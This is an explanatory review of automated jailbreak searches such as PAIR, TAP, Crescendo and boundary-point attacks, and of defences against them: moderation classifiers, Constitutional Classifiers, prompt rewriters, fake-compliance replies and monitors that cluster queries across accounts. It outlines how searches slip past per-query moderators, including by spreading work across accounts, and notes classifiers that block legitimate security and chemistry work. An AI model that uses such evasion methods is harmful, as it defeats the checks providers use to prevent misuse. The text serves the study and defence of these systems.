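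Of the six moderators, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard classify text by whether its content is harmful. The team also asked o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, whether a text described harmful behaviour. Prompt Guard and InjecGuard, a small classifier from Li and Liu's *InjecGuard* (2024), check for attacks. GradSafe pairs each prompt with the start of a compliant answer and calculates the resulting gradients in an open-weight model. Jailbreak prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the method can recognise them, but it can't check replies.

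For each combination, Xin and colleagues calculated the share of prompts and the share of replies that the moderator flagged. The table shows the results for PAIR and TAP on GPT-4o, next to the moderators' results on prompts without a jailbreak.

| Moderator | Harmless prompts flagged | Plain harmful prompts flagged | PAIR prompts flagged | TAP prompts flagged | PAIR replies flagged | TAP replies flagged |
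|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 48% | 64% | 12% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 38% | 63% | 25% | 21% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 27% | 40% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 36% | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 53% | 79% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 69% | 58% |

The attacks made the harmful requests harder to recognise. Llama Guard flagged 96% of plain harmful prompts but only 63% of TAP's and 38% of PAIR's. OpenAI's service also flagged a smaller share of the disguised prompts than of the plain ones. Moderators can still recognise the request often enough to be useful to a provider, but a single check can easily miss it.

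How often a moderator flags a search's prompts also depends on the target model. On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard flagged 87% of the prompts from both attacks. Without a moderator, PAIR succeeded on 94% of requests against Mistral-7B and 54% against GPT-4o, while TAP succeeded on 98% and 41%. Perhaps a thinly disguised request is enough to jailbreak a weakly defended model, while a search against a stronger one has to find a better disguise. Similarly, Xin and colleagues noticed that when attacks succeeded against two Llama models that resisted most of them, the prompts and replies tended to be harder to detect.

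The rates for replies are low partly because they include refusals, which contain nothing to flag. PAIR succeeded on only 54% of requests against GPT-4o, so a perfect output moderator would have flagged about 54% of the replies, but OpenAI's service flagged 12%. On Mistral-7B, where nearly every TAP attack succeeded, OpenAI's service flagged only 34% of the replies, while o3 flagged 95%. Some of the difference may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, since GPT-4 judged success by its own standard and not by the moderation service's categories.

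Spreading a request over a conversation didn't hide it either. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates by building on the model's own answers. Llama Guard flagged 95% of Crescendo's inputs to GPT-4o and 96% to GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's service flagged 76% for both models.

Xin and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of attacks in which the moderator flagged neither the prompt nor the reply. An unflagged attack passes even if the model refuses, so the pass rate is not a success rate. Some of the published pass rates are also impossible. For PAIR on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the prompts, so at most 1% of attacks could have passed, yet the listed pass rate is 29%. The detection rates are a safer basis for comparison.

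Mu and colleagues measured every query an attack sent, but Xin and colleagues measured only the final prompts, so their results show only whether a moderator would recognise the finished prompt. During a search, the moderator has many earlier chances to recognise the attack, although the earlier candidates may be easier or harder to recognise than the final one.

### Does the evidence depend on an over-sensitive detector?

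Prompt Guard flagged all of the harmless prompts in Xin and colleagues' test. Its near-perfect results on PAIR and TAP are therefore no evidence that those attacks are recognisable, since a moderator that flags everything will detect any attack.

A fairer measure is the difference between the share of attacks a moderator flags and the share of harmless prompts it flags. For TAP on GPT-4o, the difference is 83 percentage points for o3, 67 for GradSafe, 59 for OpenAI's service, 57 for Llama Guard, 18 for InjecGuard and zero for Prompt Guard. For PAIR, it is 80 points for o3 but only 32 for Llama Guard. Four of the six moderators distinguish TAP's prompts from harmless ones fairly well, but only o3 does so reliably for both attacks.

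The false-positive rates are probably higher than these moderators would produce on everyday traffic, because each harmless prompt was on the same topic as a harmful one. One of the false alarms was a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. The exact rates are also uncertain, because a chart in the same paper implies 2% for GradSafe instead of 12%, and 10% for Llama Guard instead of 6%.

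Xin and colleagues' conclusion that at least one moderator can detect nearly every technique also needs qualification. It is almost automatically true when Prompt Guard is among the moderators, and otherwise rests largely on o3, which flagged between 73% and 98% of PAIR's prompts, depending on the target, and between 96% and 99% of TAP's. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds. A provider that used o3 on all its traffic would spend most of that time and money checking harmless queries.

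Prompt Guard's results come mainly from how Xin and colleagues used it. They added its scores for "jailbreak" and "injection" and flagged any prompt that totalled more than 0.99, according to their appendix. This combined score estimates whether a text contains any instruction, harmful or not, and nearly everything a user types into a chatbot is an instruction. Meta's *Model Card* recommends the combined score only for outside material, such as search results, where any instruction is suspicious, and the jailbreak label alone for users' own prompts.

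Other tests of the same classifier produced very different error rates:

| Test of Prompt Guard | Attacks flagged | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Card*, jailbreaks from a dataset not used in training | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Li and Liu, as an injection detector | 97.1% | 73% |
| Xin and colleagues, combined score, TAP on GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| Mu and colleagues, jailbreak label only, PAIR's queries | 20% | About 0.03% |

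The last figure in the table comes from a different stage of Mu and colleagues' study, in which they sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. They report 0.1 flagged queries per harmful request for this stage, which for 50 harmful requests is about five flagged queries out of 20,000.

This is good evidence that an over-sensitive detector did not inflate PAIR's count. At that rate, 140 harmless queries would produce almost no flags, while PAIR's 140 queries produced 27. Even at 5.3%, the highest false-positive rate in the *Model Card* for any of its jailbreak test sets, 140 harmless queries would produce only about seven. The comparison somewhat favours the detector, because Alpaca's instructions are mostly short and plain. A fairer test would use harmless prompts as long and elaborate as PAIR's, such as detailed requests for fiction.

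Li and Liu show why such a test matters. Their NotInject dataset contains 339 harmless prompts with words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Prompt Guard classified fewer than 1% of them correctly. Another classifier, ProtectAIv2, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu found that it had put most of its weight on the word "ignore" and very little on the rest of the sentence.

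Setting a classifier to flag few harmless prompts can make it miss attacks, however. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* compares the first and second versions of Prompt Guard on a private set of jailbreaks. When Meta set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks, while the larger model of the second version caught 97.5%. Meta also dropped the injection label, which it had found "too broad to be useful", and now tells developers on its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page to switch to the new version.

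*JailbreakRadar* (2024), another comparison of attacks and defences, also suggests that the first version of Prompt Guard missed many queries. In its tests, Prompt Guard reduced the success of nearly all attacks based on human-written prompts to zero, but TAP still succeeded on 59% of requests. Human-written jailbreaks circulate widely and often share the same phrases, so a classifier can learn them from examples, whereas TAP writes new prompts for each request.

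Newer moderators make fewer mistakes on prompts like those in NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two suspicious words and 2.65% of those with three. Granite, the worst moderator it tested, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. But a moderator can also do well on NotInject without checking for injections at all. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 got 99.7% of the NotInject prompts right but caught only 28% of actual attacks.

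PAIR's 27.4 flagged queries therefore probably underestimate what a provider could detect. OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard flagged between 38% and 87% of PAIR's finished prompts across the seven targets, but only 5% and 6% of harmless prompts. At the same rates, they would have flagged between 53 and 122 of the 140 queries Mu and colleagues sent per harmful request. This is a rough estimate because it applies results for finished prompts to whole searches and to a different target.

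## What happens when a moderator blocks a candidate during the search?

When a moderator blocks a candidate, the jailbreak search loses its most useful feedback, the target's reply. If a moderator had flagged the fourth query in the banana game, the search would have received a block notice instead of the fruit description it used to build the winning prompt.

The attacker also can't tell whether the target model would have answered or refused a blocked prompt, because the notice is the same either way. The search may therefore discard a candidate that works on the model.

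### When the check runs

How much the attacker loses depends on when the moderator acts. An input check that runs before the model starts reveals none of the model's output, but it adds its own running time to every user's wait.

In the design by Yin and colleagues, the moderation check runs while the model generates its reply, and the system holds the reply until the verdict. This reveals just as little as running the two steps in sequence and avoids most of the added delay. If the check takes two seconds and the reply takes five, the user waits about five seconds instead of seven.

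The extra time allows a more elaborate check. Yin and colleagues' moderator reduces the prompt to a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and compares the result with the original. Disguised requests tend to lose pieces when rebuilt this way. A second branch evaluates the original prompt directly. Together, the two branches reduced attack success from 29.3% to 10.0% on one set of jailbreaks and from 15.2% to 0.1% on another set whose prompts imitated code. They also flagged 2.2% of a set of ordinary instructions, which would be a lot of false alarms for a busy service.

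An output check that runs while the reply is streaming reveals more to the attacker, who keeps any text that arrived before the reply was stopped. A reply that breaks off after two helpful sentences also shows that the model was complying. The check therefore has to stop the reply quickly. During one test of Anthropic's classifiers, a flaw in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the team traced the result to this flaw.

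### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented moderators in commercial use, a pair of Anthropic classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. Anthropic trained them from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sorts topics into allowed and forbidden. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

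The training data is mostly synthetic:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts on the topics in the constitution, and then replies to them.
2. Other models translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. An automated red team invents further attacks.
4. The developers add harmless prompts and replies, so that the classifiers also learn what to leave alone.

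The developers then fine-tune language models on the labelled texts. To forbid something new, they edit the constitution and generate new data.

The output classifier has to judge text that isn't finished. In training, each complete text has a label y, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not, and the classifier predicts that label after every token. Training minimises

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t)

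where p_t is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the whole text is harmful. L_BCE grows as the prediction moves away from the label, and the sum runs over all positions in the text. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, included with weight λ to keep training stable. As training proceeds, p_t gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. This matches real use, since the system can't take back a stop once it has cut off a reply.

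Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to sell.

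On a random tenth of the participants' prompts, adding the input classifier to the safety-trained model cut the attack success rate from 14% to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The participants were trying to get past the classifiers, and many had softened their questions to do so. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a much longer list of allowed topics. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, this version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. Harmless chemistry questions triggered more false alarms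 than the average suggests.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, an average of nearly 900 each. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another jailbreak was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some of the questions.

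The conditions helped the attackers. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from an unprotected model and reported to participants whether it was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers on what it found.

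### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks got past the original pair of classifiers because neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together while the model is still writing. Two of the attackers' disguises also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%.

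Reading everything in context took 50% more computation than running the original pair, so the team split the job between two classifiers. A small one screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the target model's own internal states:

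p = σ(w·a + b)

In this formula, a is the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. Because the model already computes a, the probe adds almost no computation. In one worked example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering it.

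The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. The two make different mistakes, so the combination catches more than either does alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output.

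Red teams attacked each version. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a version to answer more than five of the eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computation, relative to the original pair | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
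| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the extra computation required, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% when the final system protects Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have yielded 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would have yielded one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

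The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from running the final system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The drop is smaller when compared with the team's own rebuilt version of the original pair, which refused 0.073% according to the table. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Since some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, 0.05% is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of all traffic. The false alarm rate could be much higher for someone who works in chemistry or biology.

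### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it made the margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch, knowingly accepting many more false alarms. A jailbreak that moves the boundary only slightly then unblocks some requests in the margin, while the dangerous requests beyond it stay blocked.

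A later post by Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as the safety margin |
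| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

The second row includes work that many security professionals do every day. The classifier can't verify who is asking or whether a company has hired them to test its systems, so it blocks these professionals along with the attackers.

When Fable 5 hands a blocked request to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, it notifies the user. The search gets a full reply from Opus 4.8, but that reply contains little information about how Fable 5 would have answered. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, cited early data from Anthropic in which fewer than 5% of sessions triggered this switch. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because one session can contain many queries and the classifiers cover different subjects.

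Within days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

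Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called it narrow and argued that it didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In the company's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. On that evidence, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The analysis considered the severity still contested.

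CNAS also points to a more worrying result in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time, but this rate doesn't show how well it handles new ones. Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's table lists as benign. The company's announcement gave no figure for the increase.

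Developers can also make a classifier more permissive after launch. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

### Defences that learn during the attack

Blocking withholds feedback from a search. Two defences published in October 2025 alter the feedback instead.

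In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put a small language model in front of the target to rewrite every prompt. They first trained it to recover the plain harmful request from a disguised one. Then they rewarded it when its rewritten prompts led the target to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. The attacker therefore sees a reply to a prompt they didn't write, which makes it harder to tell which of their changes mattered.

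The rewriter keeps learning while it is in use. Whenever the target refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that similar prompts will be refused too. Because successive prompts in a search are similar, each refusal makes the search's later prompts more likely to be refused.

Near-identical prompts create a problem of their own, because they all push the rewriter in the same direction and can distort it. The team therefore splits each update g into a part that points the same way as recent updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥. It then applies

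g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ set to 0.01, so that repetition has almost no effect. Without this step, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often. The system also mixes in old training examples, so that the rewriter doesn't forget how to handle ordinary prompts.

The table shows how often PAIR and TAP succeeded, with Llama Guard as the judge. For each attack tested, the rewriter's training data excluded that attack.

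| Target | Attack | No defence | Rewriter without further learning | Rewriter that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | PAIR | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | TAP | 62% | 41% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | PAIR | 98% | 61% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | TAP | 91% | 45% | 32% |

Even with the full defence, about a quarter to a third of the attacks succeeded, so it would need a moderator alongside it.

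Responses to harmless prompts did not get worse on average. Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a good human-written answer. It fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini, probably because the rewriter also made vague questions clearer. But an average can hide individual refusals. If the target wrongly refuses an honest question, the system trains on that refusal and may start refusing similar questions from other people. The test stream also mixed thousands of harmful prompts with harmless ones, a far higher proportion of attacks than most services receive. The constant retraining also requires extra computation.

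### Replies that pretend to be jailbreaks

The other defence makes the search stop too early, as TAP did when a weak evaluator mistook failures for successes. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, a system designed to cause this mistake deliberately. When the target refuses, a second model writes a reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, such as a meaningless string of code presented as the instructions the attacker wanted.

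If S_j is the attacker's judge and S_g is a perfect judge, each giving 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, ProAct looks for replies that maximise

S_j × (1 − S_g)

This equals 1 only when the attacker's judge accepts a harmless reply. ProAct has no access to that judge, so it tests each fake reply on its own judge and rewrites the reply until its judge accepts it or ProAct reaches a limit. The model that writes the fake reply receives only a short summary of the topic, which lowers the risk that it produces something harmful.

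ProAct reduced PAIR's success rate from 58% to 1% and TAP's from 78% to 0% on 100 requests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It was less effective against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 100% to 52% on one small open-weight model, and only from 97% to 78% on another set of requests. ProAct was probably less effective here because it acts only after the model refuses, and a gradual conversation may give the model little to refuse.

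A moderator can also trigger ProAct's fake replies. On GPT-4.1 mini, an output filter alone held X-Teaming's success rate to between 8% and 26%, depending on the set of requests, and adding ProAct lowered that range to between 0% and 2%. The filter alone has to recognise every dangerous turn of an attack, whereas one correct detection may be enough to end the search when ProAct is added.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that ordinary refusals help attackers because each one reveals what to change. Their evidence is a sample of PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter. Of these, 12% had succeeded by the first step, 36% by the third and all by the fifth. The sample included only successful attacks, so the last figure had to be 100%. Repeated guessing would also make the share of successes rise over time, so the experiment doesn't show how much the refusals contributed.

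Stronger judges did little to protect the attacker from the fakes. GPT-5 gave 100 of them an average score of 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how fully they complied with the request. But a person who wants to use the answer will eventually notice that it is worthless and can start again, so the defence works best against unsupervised software.

ProAct also carries a serious risk for honest users. Suppose a nurse asks which dose of a drug is dangerous and the model wrongly refuses. After an ordinary refusal, the nurse knows to look elsewhere. ProAct would replace the refusal with text designed to look like a detailed answer. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured this on a benchmark of harmless formatting instructions, such as keeping to a word count. Models rarely refuse those, so the test hardly ever triggered the defence.

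Anthropic had a related problem with a hidden safeguard in Fable 5. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, people doing legitimate machine-learning research could not tell that it had affected their results. The company replied that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false alarms, but admitted that choosing one had been "the wrong tradeoff". A visible safeguard is easier to get around, so it has to block more harmless requests to stay effective.

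### A block is still feedback

A notice that shows only whether a candidate was blocked can carry up to one bit of feedback. Kaneko and Baldwin also prove that, for a yes-or-no property with equally likely answers, an attacker can come close to their minimum number of queries on average, as long as each reply carries some information. By this reasoning, a moderator that reveals very little makes a search much longer but not impossible.

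UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* confirmed this in February 2026 with an automated attack whose only feedback was whether each query was blocked. The attack defeated two deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000. It triggered many flags, which would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned, but it ran on accounts exempt from bans.

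## How can a provider recognise a search spread over many queries?

The boundary-point attack got past moderators that judged each query separately, and its developers at UK AISI called for supplementing such moderators with batch-level monitoring. A set of queries can be strong evidence of a search even when each query is weak evidence on its own.

Suppose a moderator flags 20% of a search's queries, roughly Prompt Guard's rate for PAIR, and 5% of harmless ones. A single flag is weak evidence of a search, because harmless queries vastly outnumber those from searches. But in a group of 100 queries, the moderator would flag about 20 if the group came from a search and about 5 if it was harmless. A provider that investigated every group with at least 12 flags would catch about 99% of searches and wrongly investigate about 0.4% of harmless groups. This calculation assumes that flags are independent,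 which they aren't, since a chemist's harmless questions, for example, can trigger the same moderator repeatedly.

The calculation also assumes that the provider knows which 100 queries belong together. Grouping them by account is easy, but an attacker can use several accounts or mix an attack with ordinary requests. The alternative is to group queries by similarity, which researchers tried first on images and later on text.

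### Near-duplicate images

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, such as "dog" or "cat". An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong label. To find one with black-box access, software submits thousands of slightly different copies of a picture and uses the returned labels to choose the next change. The final picture has to stay close to the original, so many of the queries are close to one another.

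In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) used this closeness to detect attacks in progress. Their system keeps a history of each user's recent queries. A neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists, even if one is a rotated or shifted copy of the other. Storing these lists instead of the pictures takes less space and reduces the privacy risk.

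For each new query, the system finds the 50 most similar queries in the same user's history and averages their distances from the new one. It flags the new query if the average is below a threshold. The team chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training pictures if someone submitted them in random order.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered 6,377 detections over about 325,000 queries and the other 288 over about 14,700. Both averaged one detection every 51 queries. This is the maximum rate if the system clears the history after each detection, because it then needs 50 new queries for comparison. If the provider closed the account after each detection, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

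An attacker with enough accounts could still carry on, because the system compares queries only within an account. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared each query with those of all users. Doing this directly is far too slow: comparing one picture with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Their system, Blacklight, therefore reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the picture's colour values, which removes very small changes.
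2. It puts the values in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and 3,053 such runs.
3. It converts each run into a hash, a number that looks random and that nobody can feasibly convert back. A secret value added to the calculation keeps attackers from predicting the hashes.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

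Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes, for example 25 of the 50, with that of an earlier query. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so nearly all of the fingerprint stays the same. Unrelated pictures share almost no hashes.

Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, though one type took an average of just under 40. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the earlier system. Rejecting queries has an advantage over banning accounts, because an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts and an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm. The provider clears the fingerprints every day or two to limit storage.

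*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested four such defences, including Blacklight, against later attacks designed to evade them. For each defence, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time.

Honest queries can also resemble one another, which causes false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a security camera, which produces many nearly identical frames. The paper's system adds a check on how the classifier's outputs change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier outputs, so the outputs are correlated, while those for ordinary camera frames should vary independently. On sequences that mixed honest and attack queries, the system detected 100% of attack sequences with a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 97% and 42%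 for another leading system.

### What changes with text

Li and colleagues left text to future work. An image attack has to end with a picture close to the original, but a jailbreak prompt can use any wording that gets the forbidden answer. In the banana game, "Which long yellow fruit do people peel?" and "What are cartoon monkeys always eating?" have the same aim but no words in common, so hashes of short runs of text would not connect them.

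A text embedding may connect them. Like the image encoder's output, it is a list of numbers, and a model calculates it so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and is close to 0 if they have little in common. But questions with related meanings can have different aims. For example, a gardener's question about growing bananas could be closer to the first question than the question about monkeys is.

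Honest users also send similar queries when they rephrase a question after a poor answer, ask for another draft, or paste in the next error message from the same program. Each of these queries depends on the previous reply, so a timing check like that of Lee and colleagues would probably help less with text. A provider needs evidence beyond similarity that a group of queries is suspicious.

The simplest way to get such evidence is to look at everything one user has sent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a design in which the provider keeps a buffer of each user's past queries and replies, and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. This works only if the provider can recognise the user from one query to the next. Some of the same researchers then extended the idea to evidence from many accounts.

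### Clustering requests from all users

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, set out to detect attackers who divide a harmful task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. They cite a real case from 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The monitor by Brown and colleagues is meant to do this automatically and before the attack is over. It handles each request in six steps:

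1. A standard monitor, a language model that reads only the current conversation, scores the request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
2. An embedding model converts the conversation so far into an embedding.
3. The system assigns the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from.
4. It adds the request and its score to that cluster's buffer, unless the buffer already holds a copy.
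5. It checks whether the request or the cluster is suspicious enough for a closer look. Usually neither is, and the request goes ahead.
6. If one is, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries in the cluster, and allows or refuses the request.

For the third step, the system stores a centroid for each cluster, which is roughly the average of its embeddings. If e is the new embedding and c_j is the centroid of cluster j, the system chooses

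j* = the j for which e · c_j is largest

If this largest value is below a threshold τ, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster j*, and that cluster's centroid moves slightly towards the request. With τ at 0.7, a request that scores 0.55 and 0.82 against two clusters joins the second, while one that scores 0.55 and 0.61 starts a new cluster.

A request goes to the second model if its own score is high but not high enough for a refusal. It also goes there if the k highest scores in the cluster's buffer add up to a set threshold. Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1.5. Three requests with scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 add up to 1.65 and trigger a review, although none would have done so alone. A busy cluster of 1,000 harmless requests with scores of 0.05 reaches only 0.15. Adding up all its scores would give 50, so popular topics would constantly set off false alarms.

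The second model is instructed to treat similar requests from different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It is also instructed to ignore any instructions in the text under review, since an attacker may have written them for that model.

Reading many conversations with a language model is expensive, so the design keeps this rare. The cost of one request is

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

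The first term is the compute used by the standard monitor's check, which doesn't depend on how much history the system holds. The second is the compute needed to compare an embedding of d numbers with M centroids and sort the results. C is the compute used by the second model, and q is 1 if the request goes to that model and 0 if not. Without clusters, the system would have to compare each request with all N earlier conversations, and regrouping them all would take on the order of dN² operations. If a million conversations fell into 2,000 clusters, each new request would need 2,000 comparisons instead of a million.

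To test the monitor, the team hid attacks on 50 cybersecurity exercises in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1 or 100 to 1 (27,200 to 272). The standard monitor and the stateful one both used GPT-4.1 mini. A campaign, meaning all the conversations in one attack, counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

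| Harmless to harmful | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 to 1 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 to 1 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 to 1 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 to 1 | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 to 1 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

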